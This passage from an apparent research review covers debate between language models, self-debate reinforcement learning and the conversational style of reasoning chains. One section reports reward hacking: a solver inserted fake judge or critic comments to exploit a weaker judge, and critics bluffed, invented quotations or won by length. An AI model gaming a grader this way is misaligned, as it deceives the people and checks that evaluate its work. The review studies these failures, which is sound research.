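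Using different models in a debate may help because they make different mistakes, or because weaker models adopt a stronger model's answers. An experimenter could separate these explanations by comparing the group with its best member working alone, giving both the same total number of tokens, and recording which model's answer becomes the final one when the models disagree.

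## Training on self-debate, and reasoning models that argue within one chain of thought

Most of the copies in the debates so far were not trained to debate, but researchers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on its own disagreements. The model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can reward a copy for reaching the right answer or for convincing a judge, and the model learns different habits from each.

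### Learning from two of the model's own answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, rewarded right answers. Their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, uses mathematics problems with known answers and works as follows:

1. The model writes eight independent solutions to each problem. A right final answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1.
2. The software discards problems on which all eight solutions got the same score.
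3. For half of the remaining problems, the software picks two of the eight solutions. In one version of the method it picks them at random. In the other, it picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
4. A new prompt presents one solution as the model's own earlier reply and the other as another agent's. It tells the model to list the conflicts between them, find the faulty steps, and either defend its answer or switch.
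5. The model writes four or eight new solutions, which earn +1 or −1 in the same way. The software then updates the parameters using both the first solutions and the new ones.

The software adjusts each score by subtracting the mean of all the scores for the same prompt and dividing by their standard deviation. If six of eight solutions are right, and right solutions score +1 and wrong ones −1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right solution then counts as +0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73. The second step discards problems where all eight solutions have the same score, because every adjusted score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

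The procedure gives a copy the same reward for rightly conceding as for rightly defending its answer, and no reward for winning itself, so it prepares a model for multi-agent debate rather than for defending an assigned side. The two most common answers may both be wrong, in which case the model has to find a third.

### What private critique adds to the theory

Choi and colleagues had proved that debate brings no expected gain if copies only count each other's answers. Liu and colleagues add a term for what a copy works out for itself from the reasoning it reads, which they call private critique. If a copy's belief in the right answer is *p* before a round, its expected belief afterwards is

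*p* + *δ* / (*S* + *m* + *wn*), where *δ* = *a* − *mp*.

Here *S* is the total weight the copy already gives to all the answers. Private critique adds a weight of *m*, of which *a* goes to the right answer on average. Each of the *n* answers the copy reads adds a weight of *w*. The critique advantage, *δ*, is positive when private critique favours the right answer more strongly than the copy's existing belief does.

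In the earlier example, each of five copies started with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer was 0.6. Suppose private critique adds a weight of 2, of which 1.6 goes to the right answer. Then *δ* = 1.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4, and the expected belief rises to 0.6 + 0.4 / (5 + 2 + 5) ≈ 0.63. If only 1.2 of the added weight went to the right answer, *δ* would be zero and the expected belief would stay at 0.6.

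Later rounds help less. The copy's total weight is now 12, so the same advantage would raise the belief by only 0.4 / 19 ≈ 0.02. Debate also makes the copies' answers more alike, which weakens a vote. Liu and colleagues estimate that *N* copies whose answers have a correlation of *ρ* count as about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, five copies count as only about 1.7 votes. Together, these effects could explain why accuracy in their debates usually rose for a round or two and then fell.

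The theorem assumes that *δ* is positive but doesn't prove that training makes it positive, so Liu and colleagues counted how often copies of Qwen3-4B changed their answers in the first round. After self-debate training, 9.4% of answers changed from wrong to right and 2.2% from right to wrong, compared with 5.3% and 3.3% after ordinary training.

It is less clear that better criticism caused the improvement. A model graded the copies' critiques, and the average grade rose from 3.2 to 3.7 out of 9. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the grade for correctness rose only from 0.46 to 0.47 out of 3. Yet the proportion of answers that changed from wrong to right on the same problems more than doubled, from 4.7% to 10.7%. The trained copies may have become better at recognising a right solution without becoming much better at explaining the errors in a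 wrong one.

### Gains alone and in debate

The table compares self-debate training, using the two most common answers, with the same kind of reinforcement learning without debates. The figures are average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Model and training | Single answer | Vote among five | After one round of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 30.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-debate | 32.3% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
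| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 51.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, self-debate | 52.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-debate | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Self-debate training improved every figure, and it helped most in debates. With Qwen3-8B, a round of debate raised the vote by 4.9 points after self-debate training but lowered it by 0.6 points after ordinary training.

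Self-debate training also takes more computation than ordinary training, so Liu and colleagues ran a shorter version on Qwen3-4B that used less. Accuracy after debate was still 55.8%, compared with 52.9% for ordinary training, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement in debate. But the vote before the debate scored 51.8%, one point below ordinary training. Some of the model's improvement when working alone may therefore come from the longer training.

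A vote among five answers is also a weak baseline, because five copies write ten answers in a one-round debate. In a separate evaluation, Liu and colleagues report votes among 32 answers per question on three of the tests and four on the other. For the models with self-debate training, these votes averaged 37.4%, 60.2% and 65.0%, all higher than the debates. But the votes used more answers on most of the tests and the evaluation software differed, so the results don't settle whether a trained model should use extra computation for debate or for more independent attempts.

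The benefits were smaller outside mathematics. On four tests of common sense, medicine and people's preferences, self-debate training raised average accuracy after debate from 70.7% to 73.8%, but a vote taken before the debate was already 73.6% accurate. The models' summaries of news articles matched the reference summaries less closely after each round of debate, with or without self-debate training. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the training reduces belief entrenchment.

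### Training debaters to win

Rewarding a model for winning debates requires a judge but not known answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. The software played out the rest of the debate from each one, and the judge's final confidence in that side became the speech's score. Training then made the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring speech. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts.

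The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, even though no reward depended on the right answer. Training a lone adviser to persuade the judge didn't improve accuracy. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the adviser quoted less and repeated itself more.

The gain still didn't depend on rebuttals. Judges were right 68% of the time with a single adviser, 75% after reading two advisers who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 77% after a debate. Debates with one round, and so without replies, gave the same accuracy as debates with two. Untrained debaters had shown the same pattern, so at least in this experiment, training to win didn't make replies more useful.

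In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. One copy solved each problem and another criticised the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged the answer eight times. For example, if it accepted the answer six times, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training on both roles updated the same parameters, while the judge stayed fixed.

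Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's errors, which is known as reward hacking. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included comments written as if by the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

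The critic also learned some bad habits. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, so the mere fact that it objected became less informative. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves too little room to explain subtle errors. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

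Rebuttals helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its chain of thought and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the solver respond with a rebuttal made the judge more accurate and raised the solver's own accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. But many of the rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that the judge could follow a sound rebuttal. Early trials with the normal judge found no benefit from a rebuttal.

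When the right answers are known, rewarding them directly works better than training on a judge's verdicts, and it reached a peak accuracy of 77.3% in the same experiment. Training on verdicts is meant for questions without an answer key, but researchers have tested it on questions that have one because they need the answers to measure the result. A model may find it easier to fake a sound argument on a disputed question than in mathematics.

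### Several voices in one chain of thought

The case for debating a second copy assumes that a model working alone mostly adds reasons for its first answer. That assumption is less likely to hold for reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. Kim, Lai and colleagues argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) that these chains work well because they resemble a conversation among people with different views.

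They collected chains on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models built on the same bases. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each chain and counted four features of conversation: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them. It also estimated how many distinct voices the chain contained, gave each voice a personality profile, and assigned each word to a voice. In a chain about rewording one sentence, it found seven voices, including one that proposed wordings and another that objected when a wording changed the meaning.

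To check this method, the researchers removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates. The model's estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers, and it assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test didn't measure how often the model would find several voices in an essay by one person who asks questions and changes course. A set of single-author texts would have been a useful control.

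After adjusting for the problem and the chain's length, DeepSeek R1's chains were 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek V3's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. This comparison is correlational, and reinforcement learning changed many things about R1 at once, so the conversational style could be a by-product of whatever made it more accurate. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model only for right answers and correct formatting, and self-questioning and conflict became more common as accuracy rose. The style can therefore develop without a direct reward, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused the improvement.

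The researchers also ran two experiments that changed the model or its training. In the first, they used a small model derived from R1 and a tool that separates its internal activity into thousands of features. One feature is active on expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". The researchers strengthened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

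This is causal evidence that the feature improves accuracy on these puzzles, but the voices may not be the reason. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results about six more times per chain, and checking is an obvious way to solve such a puzzle. Strengthening other conversational features chosen at random improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening unrelated features, so most of the large gain seems to come from this particular feature rather than from conversation in general.

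In the second experiment, two models with 3 billion parameters learned from solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues, before reinforcement learning on the number puzzles. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 38% if it had trained on dialogues and 28% if it had trained on monologues. After 150 steps, Llama 3.2 3B scored 40% and 18%, respectively. The format of the training text affected how fast these small models learned, but the dialogues may also have contained more checking or more varied attempts. A version of Qwen trained on neither kind of text eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

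A reasoning model's chain can therefore include some of the objections that a second copy would raise, which fits DeepSeek R1's lower entrenchment in the direct comparison. But a model reasoning alone can drop an objection a sentence after raising it, while a copy with an assigned side has to keep arguing for it. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy and style, not how beliefs changed, so their results can't show whether a model fairly considers the objections in its chain. Researchers could test this by giving a reasoning model and two debating copies of it the same token budget, then comparing how often the first answer changes when it is wrong and when it is right.

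### Rewards for questions without known answers

Most of these methods rely on mathematics or puzzles, where software can check the answer. For questions about philosophy or policy, researchers need another target. The earlier post on truth-seeking, by a fellow of Anthropic's safety programme, explores what that target could be. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own beliefs through reasoning.

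The author built about a dozen model graders to detect three faults: hiding confusion about a concept, giving a less useful answer to avoid offence, and repeating common wisdom. The best grader was based on debate, and its scores on a set of difficult conceptual questions had a correlation of 0.595 with human ratings after calibration on three human-rated examples. Two committees of conference reviewers agree about this well, though reviewing papers is a different task. The 0.595 is probably a little too high if the author used the same questions to choose the best grader.

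A grader that agrees with people may stop doing so once a model trains on its scores, as Kenton and colleagues' experiment showed when the solver exploited the judge. The author says it is unclear whether the correlation between the grader and people would persist after such training.

No method in the author's comparison of training targets improved accuracy on forecasting questions, though rewarding a model directly for good Brier scores did improve its forecasts. Rewarding a model for mentioning considerations that people had raised in their own answers led to large gains on other measures and subjects. This seemed to make models better at thinking of considerations but not at weighing them, and adding Brier-score training afterwards worked poorly. The author describes the study as groundwork and warns against treating it as conclusive.
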